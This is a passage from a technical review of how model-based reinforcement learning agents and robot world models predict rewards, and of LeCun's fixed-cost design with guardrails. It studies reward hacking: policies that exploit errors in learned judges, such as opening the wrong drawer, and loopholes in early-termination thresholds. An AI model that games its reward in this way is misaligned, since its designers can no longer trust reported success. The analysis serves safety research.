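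These formulas apply only to real steps. In imagination, a reward network supplies every reward, and it trains jointly with the world model, as in the other early Dreamer agents. But Wu and colleagues kept the actor's and critic's gradients out of the world model, because those would make its predictions too optimistic. They also mention that a designer could apply a hand-written reward to the decoded sensor readings, which would turn the agent into a program robot. This would take some extra work for the A1, because its inputs are motor angles, orientations and angular velocities, and a decoder that reproduces them would not output the forward speed that most of the reward depends on.

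A sensor rule can keep rewards correct when lighting changes. The XArm stood near large windows and had trained after dark. Its performance collapsed at sunrise, then recovered over about 5 hours of further training. Sunlight changed the camera images but not the gripper reading, so the real rewards presumably stayed correct while the networks adapted. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward network, the dynamics model or the actor had failed.

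### DiWA's frozen classifier

Many robot tasks have no convenient sensor for success, so designers train a classifier to detect it. They can freeze the classifier before the policy starts training, retrain it as the policy changes, or make it an output of the world model, so that it shares weights with the rest of that model.

Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025), in *DiWA*, chose a frozen judge. Their method improves a robot's skills without any physical practice beyond the original recordings:

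1. A world model similar to DreamerV2's learns from several hours of people moving the robot around by remote control. It receives no reward, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. A policy learns to imitate 50 demonstrations of one skill, such as opening a drawer.
3. A small network, the success classifier, learns to recognise from the latent state that the skill is complete. Its positive examples are the demonstration frames that show success, and its negative examples are 15% of the other frames.
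4. The policy practises in imagination, where its reward at each step is the classifier's estimated probability of success.

DiWA raised the average success rate across eight simulated tasks from 55% to 84%. A comparison method that trained in the simulator itself, with the true success signal, needed about 2.5 million steps to match this. DiWA also made a real robot arm better at opening a drawer, closing it and pushing a slider.

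On held-out frames, the classifier recognised 98% of the successes (a recall of 0.98), and 11% of the frames it accepted were not successes (a precision of 0.89). An ordinary image classifier trained on the same demonstrations had the same recall but a precision of only 0.41. Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference to the world model's latent state, which carries information from earlier frames. The classifier therefore works well partly because it relies on the agent's own representation of the world.

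Precision also depends on how common success is. Suppose a classifier accepts 98% of frames that show success and 2% of those that don't. If half of all frames show success, 98% of the frames it accepts are correct. If only one frame in a hundred does, about two-thirds of the frames it accepts are wrong. A policy that is still poor at its task produces mostly frames that don't show success. DiWA's classifier has the further handicap of never training on a failed attempt, because all its negative examples come from demonstrations that went on to succeed.

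In simulation, Chandra and colleagues could compare the classifier with a fixed reward function. They trained a second world model that also learned the state of the scene. One version of the agent used a classifier on this model's latent states, and the other decoded the latent states into the scene's state and applied the reward function. The fixed reward function often led to better policies, even though it relied on decoded predictions. A real tabletop doesn't supply the scene's state for training, so the main version of DiWA uses the classifier.

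Like Dreamer 4, DiWA penalises the policy for moving away from the behaviour it learned by imitation. Without this penalty, the policy succeeded often in imagination but considerably less often in the actual environment. With a penalty ten times the usual size, it barely improved on imitation. The policy may have exploited the classifier, the frozen dynamics or both, and the experiment doesn't show which. Chandra and colleagues advise testing versions of the policy on the physical robot during training, because progress in imagination doesn't reliably predict real performance.

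### Ending a run at 90% confidence

*Dream to Remember* reuses DiWA's classifiers to teach a robot several tasks in sequence. The policy stays frozen, and a small added module chooses the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. In imagination, the module receives a reward of 1 for each step the classifier labels a success and 0 otherwise.

An imagined run ends early once the classifier's confidence passes 0.90. Otherwise the module could keep collecting reward after finishing the task. If the drawer were open from step 10 of a 36-step run, for example, the module could collect 27 points for opening it once.

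This safeguard leaves a gap between the two thresholds. The classifier chooses between two labels, so a confidence just above 0.5 earns the point, but the run continues until confidence passes 0.90. A module that reached a state with a confidence of 0.8 at step 10 and stayed there would collect all 27 points, while one that finished the job properly would collect about 1. *Dream to Remember* lists reward hacking as a possible result of a weak imitation penalty, but doesn't link it to this gap.

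A confidence threshold also doesn't help when the classifier gives a failure a high score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a trained model that scores robot videos. Robometer's published training method ends a run when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. When the task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, this rule accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. A threshold of 0.90 might do better, and DiWA's classifiers are different networks, so these rates may not apply to DiWA.

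With these classifiers, the module raised average success on eight simulated tasks from 63.7% to 74.8%. On a real robot arm, it raised success on three tasks by an average of 30 percentage points.

For another set of simulated tasks, the researchers used A2World, a world model pretrained on 2.1 million robot recordings. To check first whether its predictions were good enough to learn from, they replayed the actions from 50 demonstrations inside A2World, starting from the same scenes. They then trained one imitation policy on the original recordings and another on A2World's versions. The two policies performed similarly on groups of tasks that A2World had trained on. On tasks that were new to A2World, the policy trained on the original recordings succeeded 74.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the other.

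The researchers trained no reward model for A2World because A2World's predictions were too inaccurate for optimising a policy. The module learned the new tasks in the simulator, from the simulator's own success signal. They used A2World only to rehearse earlier tasks, which requires no reward because the module just has to keep behaving as it did before.

### World-VLA-Loop and the shared reward head

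Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, put the judge inside the world model. They train a vision-language-action policy, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The world model generates video of what each movement would lead to. A small reward head uses the same internal vectors to predict whether the task has succeeded, and the two train together:

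loss = video error + λ × sum of (predicted reward − labelled reward)²

The weight λ varies with the amount of noise in the video vectors. Liu and colleagues let the reward error change the weights that generate the video because this helps counter the optimism common in robot world models. The training data for each task included about 50 successes and 50 near-misses, with labels that distinguish the two.

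Liu and colleagues checked how often the imagined video ended with the same outcome as the real attempt. Adding the reward head raised that rate from 68% to 92% and from 70% to 90% on two simulated tasks, and from 80% to 90% on a real one. Hansen and Wang found no such benefit when they added a reward head to their reproduction of Dreamer 4, but they measured general prediction quality across 200 tasks. Reward labels are more likely to help a model predict the specific distinction they label, as they did with the lever in *HarmonyDream*.

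Liu and colleagues argue that the shared vectors keep the predicted reward consistent with the predicted video, but both can be wrong at once. In the first round of training on a real task, pushing a cube into a dustpan, the policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. The world model had not learned what such a movement leads to. A separate judge might not have caught this, since it would have scored the same false video.

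New data from the real robot corrected the mistake. After each round, Liu and colleagues run the updated policy on the robot, add its successes and near-misses to the training data, and retrain the world model and reward head. The real robot's success rate at pushing the cube rose from 26.7% to 40.0% after one round and 53.3% after two. For placing a cup on a plate, it rose from 13.3% to 36.7% and then 50.0%. The second round added four successes in 30 attempts on each task, so the evidence for that gain is fairly weak.

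### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. A designer can show it a video, ask whether the robot has completed the task, and use the answer as reward. The designer then doesn't have to train a classifier for each task and can change the goal by rewriting a sentence. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies in a world model this way, but warns that the vision-language model can hallucinate successes or failures, which weakens the training.

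*RoboReward* (2026) describes basic errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

Liu and colleagues compared their reward head with Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on the same imagined videos. The head identified the real outcome correctly in 88% and 90% of cases on two simulated tasks, and Qwen3-VL in 84% and 58%. They also trained policies with each judge. Both policies started at 73.9% success:

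| Judge during training | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | 97.9% | 91.9% |
| Vision-language model | 93.9% | 88.0% |

The vision-language judge was little better than chance on the second task, yet the policy it trained ended only about 4 points behind. The two comparisons name slightly different versions of the model, so the accuracy figure may not apply exactly to the judge that trained the policy. A judge's overall accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how well the policy it trains will perform. Scattered errors may largely average out over many attempts, but an error that the policy can learn to trigger repeatedly does not.

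*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a case of the second kind. The robot had to assemble a nut, and the judge often signaled success too early. The reward from the judge kept rising during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Luo and colleagues found a failure that is harder to notice. They trained policies to open the middle drawer in an ordinary physics simulator, so a learned world model could not have caused the errors. The table shows the change in percentage points from a starting policy that succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1%. RoboReward-8B is another trained judge.

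| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised the share of runs that opened the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's signal. The success rate alone would have suggested that training with Robometer was working. Robometer also did well on the usual test of a judge. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer run. The average hid this problem because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

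These judges were all frozen. Freezing a judge prevents the policy's training from changing what counts as success, but it also leaves the judge's mistakes in place, and the policy may learn to exploit them. Retraining can correct these mistakes if the new labels come from outside the agent. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL too inaccurate to judge tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts, so it fine-tuned the model in the first round on the robot's own attempts, using success labels that were assigned when the robot was reset. The world model keeps training on new attempts in later rounds.

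Guo and colleagues also limit the judge to selecting which imagined attempts the policy imitates alongside real successes. A designer can make the judge stricter by raising the confidence required to accept an attempt. A false acceptance still adds a bad example, but the policy isn't trained to maximize the judge's score. The real success rate rose 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and the imagined attempts contributed 11.6 of those points.

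### The five questions for DayDreamer and DiWA

| Question | DayDreamer | DiWA |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes the reward on real steps? | Fixed formulas applied to sensor readings and measured positions | Nobody while the policy practises, because it takes no real steps; the classifier learned from labelled demonstrations |
| What does imagination use? | Predicted rewards and learned values | A frozen classifier's probability of success, and learned values |
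| Does the error in predicting reward change the world model? | Yes | No, the world model is already frozen when the classifier trains |
| How much of the score comes from learned value? | Usually most of it | Part of it; the value function itself learns from the classifier's scores |
| Can a designer replace the reward without retraining the rest? | No; the reward network, actor and critic all need retraining | The world model can stay, but a new skill needs its own demonstrations, classifier and policy |

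DiWA keeps reward out of its world model more completely than DayDreamer, but its policy never receives an external reward. A DayDreamer robot, like MuZero, can correct its prediction by trying a movement whose reward it has overestimated. DiWA's classifier would keep rewarding such a movement until somebody tested the policy on the real robot.

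## How errors in a reward predictor reach behaviour

Many of these agents choose or learn their actions from the predictions of a reward head or success classifier, and none of these predictors is exactly right. An error may have little effect on what an agent does, or it may determine it, depending less on the error's size than on whether it favours one behaviour over another.

### A bound on the damage

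In full, the bound that Timor and colleagues proved on the gap between real and predicted returns is

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

J is the policy's discounted return in the real environment, and Ĵ is its discounted return in imagination. ε_rew is the largest error in any single predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. L_r, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the reward, the dynamics and the policy. A Lipschitz constant limits how much an output can change per unit change in its input. If L_r is 1, for example, two states 0.1 apart can differ in reward by at most 0.1 for the same action.

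Suppose γ is 0.9, the reward and dynamics errors are both 0.1, L_r is 1, L_f is 0.5 and L_π is 0, so the policy takes the same action everywhere. The reward term is 0.1/0.1 = 1.0, and the dynamics term is 0.1 × 0.9/(0.1 × 0.55), about 1.64. The dynamics error can have a larger effect because each wrong state becomes the input to the next prediction, while a wrong reward affects only its own step.

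The dynamics term grows quickly with L_f. In the corridor, two robots in neighbouring cells that both step right usually stay one cell apart, which corresponds to an L_f of 1 and a dynamics term of 9.0. The bound no longer applies above an L_f of about 1.11, because it requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1.

Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 combinations of an environment, a policy and a flawed model. It always held, but it was usually far too high. It exceeded the actual error by a median factor of about 29 on a standard family of control problems and 286 on a set of synthetic environments. But in each group, the error in at least one case came within about 0.1% of the bound. The bound is therefore a worst-case guarantee and a poor estimate of the typical error.

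In another experiment, reward was much easier to learn than dynamics. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much data reduced the reward error by 89% and the dynamics error by only 22%. But the reward in this test came from a fixed random network that gave an informative number at every step, and rare rewards are much harder to predict.

A reward model that is accurate on real states can also fail on imagined ones. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) points out that imagined states drift from real ones, so the reward model scores increasingly inaccurate inputs. In the paper's bound, the effect of the dynamics error on the total return can grow with the square of the number of steps, while the effect of the reward model's own error grows only linearly.

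### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Timor and colleagues also studied how reward errors affect REINFORCE, a basic training method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. If each reward has a random error that averages zero and is independent of the others, the average update is still correct. The errors only add variance to the updates, and averaging over more runs reduces this added variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs. Suppose the reward for docking is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability instead of 1. A single reward is off by 0.2, but the average of 100 is typically off by about 0.02.

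Bias is an error that depends systematically on the state and action. Averaging over more runs doesn't remove it, because every run includes the same error. The agent therefore learns to maximise the true reward plus the bias.

Suppose sunlight in cell 2 looks like the charging light, and the reward head predicts 0.2 whenever the robot enters that cell. From cell 3, driving to the charger is worth 0.9. Stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever has a predicted value of 0.2/(1 − 0.81) = 1.05, so the robot never charges. If the head predicted 0.1 instead, the loop would be worth 0.53, and the robot would drive to the charger.

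A constant bias is harmless if every run has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. When success ends the run, the bias can favour policies that avoid success. If the reward head adds 0.2 to every step, wandering forever is worth 2, while docking from cell 4 is worth 1.2.

A trained reward head normally gives the same latent state the same score every time. Its errors therefore behave like bias, even if they look random across states, and generating more imagined runs won't remove them.

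### Rewards that the predictor leaves out

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the real ones on tasks that include large, rare rewards. In one task, a simulated robot arm could earn 300 points for each of three jobs on a desk. The reward predictor didn't reliably detect when the second job was done, and the agent got stuck after the first. In another task, the predictor missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped them outside it.

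Lee and colleagues suspect that ordinary training encourages these omissions. If a block touches a bin at step 4 and earns 1, a head that predicts the reward at step 5 has a squared error of 1 at both steps. Its total error is 2, compared with 1 for a head that predicts no reward. When the camera can't show the exact moment of contact, predicting no reward may be safer. Using a larger reward head made almost no difference.

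One way to make small timing errors in reward prediction matter less is to spread each reward over neighbouring steps before storing it. A reward of 9, for example, could become a reward of 1 at each of nine steps, from four steps before the event to four after it. This improved DreamerV3 on the desk task, the digging task and a task in which a robot hand rotates a block.

In Crafter, the reward head detected 15 of 19 achievements more reliably with smoothing, but the agent performed worse with two of the three types. Those two types also spread reward to the steps before an event, so the head had to anticipate success, and it predicted more rewards that never came. In a follow-up test, spreading reward only to later steps worked best, and spreading it only to earlier steps worked worst.

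Smoothing keeps the total reward of each recorded run the same, apart from an adjustment for discounting. Lee and colleagues prove that if rewards move only to later steps, an agent with access to the history of past states still has the same best policy. They give no such guarantee for a reward model that has to anticipate future rewards, because those depend on what the policy does next. Smoothing can therefore introduce new prediction errors even though the intended goal is the same. For example, the reward model might reward an agent for being about to finish a job even if the agent then turns away.

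### Predicting a sum instead of a moment

EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero, deals with the timing problem without moving any rewards. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, use Pong to explain the idea. If a player's paddle stays still while the ball approaches, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point but hard to predict the exact frame. The network therefore predicts the *value prefix*, which is the discounted sum of the rewards up to each imagined step:

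value prefix after k steps = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k

Suppose the player loses a point at step 4 but the network predicts the loss at step 3. Without discounting, the true running sums of reward over five steps are 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, and the predicted sums are 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Only the third predicted sum is wrong, whereas predictions of individual rewards would be wrong at both steps 3 and 4.

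Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary reward predictor and a value prefix predictor on the same Pong data. The ordinary predictor had a lower error on the training data, but the value prefix predictor had a much lower error on new data after five imagined steps. On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game, replacing the value prefix with ordinary reward prediction reduced EfficientZero's mean score from 1.943 to 1.482 times human performance, and its median from 1.090 to 0.552. The value prefix seemed to help most early in training.

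The value prefix changes only how the network predicts rewards. The agent's goal stays the same because MuZero's search already adds these rewards together.

### Giving reward more weight

Rewards can also go missing because another training error overwhelms them, as in the lever recordings where DreamerV2 predicted movement that hadn't happened. In those experiments, Ma and colleagues chose the weight on the reward error by hand. HarmonyDream, the method they developed from this work, adjusts it automatically. For each error L, it learns a scale σ by minimising

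L/σ + ln(1 + σ)

The first part is smaller when σ is large, and the second is smaller when σ is small. At the σ that minimises their sum, an image error of 100 contributes 0.99 to the training loss and a reward error of 1 contributes 0.62, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 1.6. The 1 inside the logarithm prevents a tiny reward error from getting an enormous weight.

With this change, DreamerV2 succeeded more than 75% of the time at a simulated pushing task and more than 90% at an assembly task. Without it, the agent learned no useful policy for either. On two other robot tasks, the change improved performance by 28 and 50 percentage points.

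HarmonyDream leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent pursues the same goal, but it gives the reward error more influence over the world model. A designer who wants to reuse the model for another task might prefer a weaker influence, even if performance on the first task suffers.

### A reward built from the agent's own values

An accurate reward head may still give a short-sighted planner no guidance. As with PETS in the corridor, every plan that stops short of the only reward scores zero, and an untrained value function doesn't help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLOPE*, train the reward head on a denser signal:

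shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ, called the potential, is a slowly updated copy of the agent's value estimate. Suppose the corridor robot's value estimates are correct. From cell 3, a step right has a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step left has 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. A planner that looks only one step ahead can now identify the correct direction from the predicted reward.

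Over a complete run, each step after the first subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. That potential is the same for every policy, so shaping with a fixed potential preserves the best policy.

SLOPE's potential changes as the agent learns. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that each fixed version of the potential preserves the best policy, but this doesn't guarantee that the whole training process will find that policy. The proof also assumes exact shaped rewards, whereas the agent plans with learned predictions of them.

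The potential is also deliberately optimistic. Training weights underestimates of value at 0.55 and overestimates at 0.45, so rare successes count for more. Performance fell when Li, Wang and colleagues made either the optimism or the shaping much stronger. They warn that aggressive shaping could also encourage a robot to try risky behaviour in unfamiliar places.

With moderate settings, SLOPE did well on a physical robot arm after about an hour of training. The table gives success rates over 20 trials. MoDem learns from the original sparse reward, and DEMO³ gives rewards for completing hand-defined stages.

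| Method | Press a button | Push a cube | Grasp a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoDem | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| DEMO³ | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| SLOPE | 100% | 65% | 65% |

In principle, a SLOPE agent still pursues the original reward. But its reward head learns partly from the agent's value estimates, so errors in those estimates also affect the predicted reward. If a designer changes the task, the old estimates remain in the reward head as well as in the value function.

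### Practising on imagined futures

Dreamer's reward head normally trains on latent states that draw on the current image, but in imagination it has to score states predicted without one. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also trains the head on predicted states. The model starts from a stored state and runs forward for up to 15 steps using the actions the agent took, but without new images, and the head learns to predict the rewards the agent received.

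A stop-gradient limits this extra training to the reward head. The ordinary reward error can still change the rest of the world model.

Li, Tian and colleagues also give the agent an explicit memory of where it has seen objects. The memory updates as the agent moves in imagination, so a landmark behind the agent can still affect the predicted reward. The table shows the change in average return in three maze environments.

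| Change | Small Memory Maze | Large Memory Maze | MiniWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the imagined-future training | +0.57 | −4.39 | +2.74 |
| Then give the reward head the memory | +5.51 | +11.39 | +1.00 |
| Both together | +6.08 | +7.00 | +3.74 |

The extra training alone had no clear effect in the small maze and did harm in the large one. The extra training therefore doesn't work reliably unless the reward head has the information it needs. Giving the reward head a memory that stayed frozen during imagination, and so became outdated, lowered the return by 5.10 in the small maze and 15.15 in MiniWorld compared with giving it no memory.

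This method keeps the original goal, because the training targets are real rewards. But those rewards exist only for actions the agent has taken, so the training can't correct a false reward prediction for an action the agent has only imagined.

### When optimisation finds the errors

A reward prediction can be wrong without misleading the agent. If the reward head doubles every reward, predicted returns double too, but the best policy stays the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, so that one earns more than the other in the real environment but less in the model. The same mistake caused by a wrong reward function is called *reward hacking*.

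The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large, continuous range of policies. Unless the model ranks every policy correctly, or treats them all as equal, it ranks at least one pair the wrong way round. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved the same for reward functions in 2022. These proofs show that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will lead the agent to it or that the mistake will be serious. The 2026 paper also derives a planning horizon within which a looser form of exploitation can't occur.

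The clearest evidence that an agent is exploiting errors in its reward predictor would be a predicted return that rises during training while the real return falls. There are few direct measurements of this for MuZero and Dreamer. Guei and colleagues found that very large searches made MuZero worse at two Atari games, which suggests that planning can amplify errors. Their result doesn't separate reward errors from errors in value or dynamics.

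Older planners give clearer examples of a gap between predicted and actual outcomes, though the errors came from the dynamics model rather than the reward. In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017), planners using several different models found actions with similar predicted rewards, but the actions found with the weaker models had much worse results when carried out. Some plans relied on an object moving without being touched, or on a robot arm passing through it. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) describes planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. Its planner abruptly changed the valves of a simulated chemical reactor, and the actual result differed greatly from the prediction.

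*Dream-MPC* reports a small difference between predicted and actual returns across three training runs on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. It suggests that short predictions and replanning at every step kept errors from building up. This evidence comes from one task, and predictions for others may be less accurate.

The drawer experiments used no learned world model, so they isolate errors in the reward. To explain why success and wrong-drawer failures rose together, Luo and colleagues use a formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the initial one:

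new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Before training, 17.2% of runs opened the correct drawer, 14.1% opened the wrong one, and the rest mostly made little progress. Suppose the judge gives both kinds of opened drawer 0.6 and the other failures 0.2, and β is 0.4. The shares become about 30%, 25% and 45%. Both kinds of opened drawer become more common because they replace low-scoring failures.

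The result is worse when a wrong action competes directly with the right one. Luo and colleagues trained a policy to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, they predicted that the judge's errors would cause trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

They then corrected the reward by redrawing each run's images before the judge scored them, putting every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position. Opening the wrong drawer therefore no longer looked like progress. With this correction, training raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This brought the learned reward closer to the intended one without retraining the judge.

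### What fresh experience can correct

Agents that keep acting in the real environment, such as MuZero and DayDreamer, can correct many of these errors. After enough unrewarded visits to the sunny cell, the corridor robot's reward head will predict 0 there, and the robot will return to the charger.

*Learning Modular Robot Locomotion from Demonstrations* (2022) uses this cycle deliberately. A policy may exploit errors in the learned model, but the next round of data comes from the states that policy visits, so training on it improves the model where the policy most needs it. *Rollback* (2026) measured such an improvement in a robot's world model. After further training on real attempts, the average image error fell from 19.52 to 12.96 on 64 recordings. These were part of the new training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model handles new attempts. In a curling-like task, the old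 model showed a stone moving when it had really stayed in the centre of the target, which would have changed the score of the imagined shot.

DayDreamer's robots used the same kind of feedback, whereas Dreamer 4 learned from fixed recordings. *Physical AI* (2026) also draws this contrast. In an offline agent, a false reward stays in the model, and more practice in imagination may make the agent better at pursuing it. Imitation penalties like those in Dreamer 4 and DiWA reduce this risk.

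Even an agent that keeps collecting experience may rarely visit the states it needs to learn about. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) trained several models of the half-cheetah only on low-reward states, then tested their reward predictions on high-reward ones. Two models that had done well at the ordinary task predicted too little reward, while another that had performed poorly predicted too much. As with MuZero's underestimates, predictions that are too low give an agent no reason to visit the states that would correct them.

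Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward head kept missing rare rewards even as the agent gained more experience in the real environment. Training more often on sequences that contained those rewards helped on the desk task, but less than smoothing the rewards did.

New data can't correct errors in the source of the reward either. If a frozen judge rewards the wrong drawer on real attempts, data from those attempts will train the reward head to predict reward for it too.

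An agent that can't collect new data can give less weight to doubtful predictions. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises parts of imagined robot runs that a separate model identifies as severely hallucinated. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much experience supports each imagined step and reduces the influence of later predictions when support is weak. It does this by multiplying λ, the weight on the imagined future in the Dreamer return, by a trust score between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.95, the imagined future is worth 0.9 and the critic's estimate is 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.88 with full trust. With a trust score of 0.2, it falls to 0.58 because most of the weight moves to the critic.

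In a controlled navigation test, acting on these trust scores cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190. During training, the method leaves the predicted reward unchanged and adjusts only how much the agent relies on distant predictions. When the agent chooses actions, it gives less weight to future rewards with low trust scores, so it may reject a good but unfamiliar plan. The trust score measures support for the predicted transition, not for the reward, so if the robot has visited the sunny cell many times under a judge that mistakes sunlight for the charging light, the score will be high and the false reward will count in full.

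## LeCun's fixed cost module and what these systems say about it

Since errors in a learned reward can affect an agent's behaviour, a designer might try to keep the objective from being learned at all. Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent whose basic drives are in a module that training can't change. The paper has no experiments, so most of the evidence about the design comes from agents that other people built for other purposes.

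### The 2022 design

The agent has six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The *world model* predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The *cost module* turns a state into a single number, the energy, which measures the agent's discomfort. The agent tries to keep it low, so a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.
- *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs.
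- The *actor* proposes actions.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other five modules to the task at hand.

The cost module has a fixed half, the intrinsic cost (IC), and a trainable half, the critic (TC):

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is a weighted sum of terms. Each term is one drive, and the weights u determine how much each drive counts. The critic is also a weighted sum, but its terms are trainable. LeCun suggests drives to avoid excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, to stand up, to be curious, to enjoy human company and to dislike human pain. He says the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or from outside, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

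The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow from a state. Memory stores each state s_τ with its time τ and its intrinsic cost, and training reduces

‖IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ)‖²

where δ is the delay between the state and the later cost. If the corridor robot's battery ran flat at step 30, for example, the critic could learn to predict that discomfort from the robot's state at step 20. The stored states may be imagined ones, so the critic, like MuZero's value output in Atari, can train partly on the model's own predictions.

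LeCun's agent can act in two modes. In Mode-2, it plans much as PETS does. The world model predicts the result of a proposed action sequence, the cost module adds up C(s) over the predicted states, and the actor improves the sequence before carrying out the first action. In Mode-1, a policy network trained to imitate those plans chooses an action directly. In this mode, the fixed cost affects behaviour only through what the policy has already learned, as reward does in a trained Dreamer.

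In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent has to learn the reward rule by trial and error. LeCun's agent has the rule built in as a function it can apply to any predicted state. This makes it a program robot with a learned critic. LeCun calls the drives intrinsic because they are inside the machine, but by the textbook's convention they would be external because the agent can't change them.

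### Guardrails and what exists in 2026

Meta AI, LeCun's employer at the time, already listed violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the intrinsic costs in its summary of the proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. LeCun later made such constraints a separate part of the design, called *guardrail objectives*. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

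In LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, a task cost measures whether a plan achieves its goal, and guardrail costs apply along the predicted sequence. In a larger version, the agent plans at several levels, each with its own guardrails. For a trip from an office in New York to Paris, the top level reduces the distance to Paris and gives the level below a subgoal, such as reaching the airport.

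The slides describe guardrails as both costs and constraints, but the two can lead to different decisions. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup past a person. One plan reaches the goal, with a task cost of 0, but passes close to the person, for a guardrail cost of 0.3. The other stops short of the goal, with a task cost of 0.5 and a guardrail cost of 0. If the planner adds the costs, it chooses the first plan. If it doubles the guardrail cost first, the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, and it chooses the second. A strict constraint would rule out the first plan regardless of the task costs. If a guardrail is only a cost, its effect on the decision depends on its weight, as with the bitrate penalty in video compression.

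LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that had raised over $1 billion by the time he lectured at Brown University, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In a description that Conffab reposted, the company promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, described the company as in a "research and building phase" and did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

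The Brown slides call the complete architecture a long-term vision. The planners they present as working systems are DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, which all measure distance to a goal. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) also describes planning as choosing a target state and searching for actions that lead there.

| Part of the design | Counterpart in the three planners |
|---|---|
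| World model trained without reward | Yes, in all three |
| Search over action sequences in latent space | Yes, in all three |
| Immutable intrinsic cost | A fixed distance formula, but no permanent drives |
| Trainable critic | None |
| Guardrail costs | None |
| Planning at several levels | None; people supplied V-JEPA 2-AC's intermediate images |
| Configurator | None |

The working planners therefore support the claim that an agent can learn about the world without reward and then plan with a fixed formula. They don't test whether a set of permanent drives would keep an agent's behaviour within limits.

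### A fixed module with changing inputs

The intrinsic cost reads the output of perception, a trained network. Suppose perception summarises the state of a robot's motor in two numbers, and a fixed cost equals the first of them. At first, an overheating motor produces (0.9, 0.2), and the cost is 0.9. After further training, the same motor might produce (0.2, 0.9), which lowers the cost to 0.2. If the world model adapts at the same time, its predictions are as accurate as before. The robot has lost most of its aversion to overheating even though no weight in the cost module has changed.

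LeWorldModel's training objective would not prevent this. It rewards accurate prediction and spreads the latent states equally in every direction, and both terms stay the same if the latent space and the dynamics model rotate together. The latent space is unlikely to rotate suddenly during training, but a new training run could easily settle on a different orientation. Self-supervised training of this kind needs an additional method to keep the fixed module connected to the right quantity.

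DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid the problem by freezing the encoder. This stabilises the inputs but doesn't make them right. DINO-WM's success with the same cost formula depended heavily on which frozen encoder it used. A frozen encoder also can't learn to represent a danger it currently leaves out.

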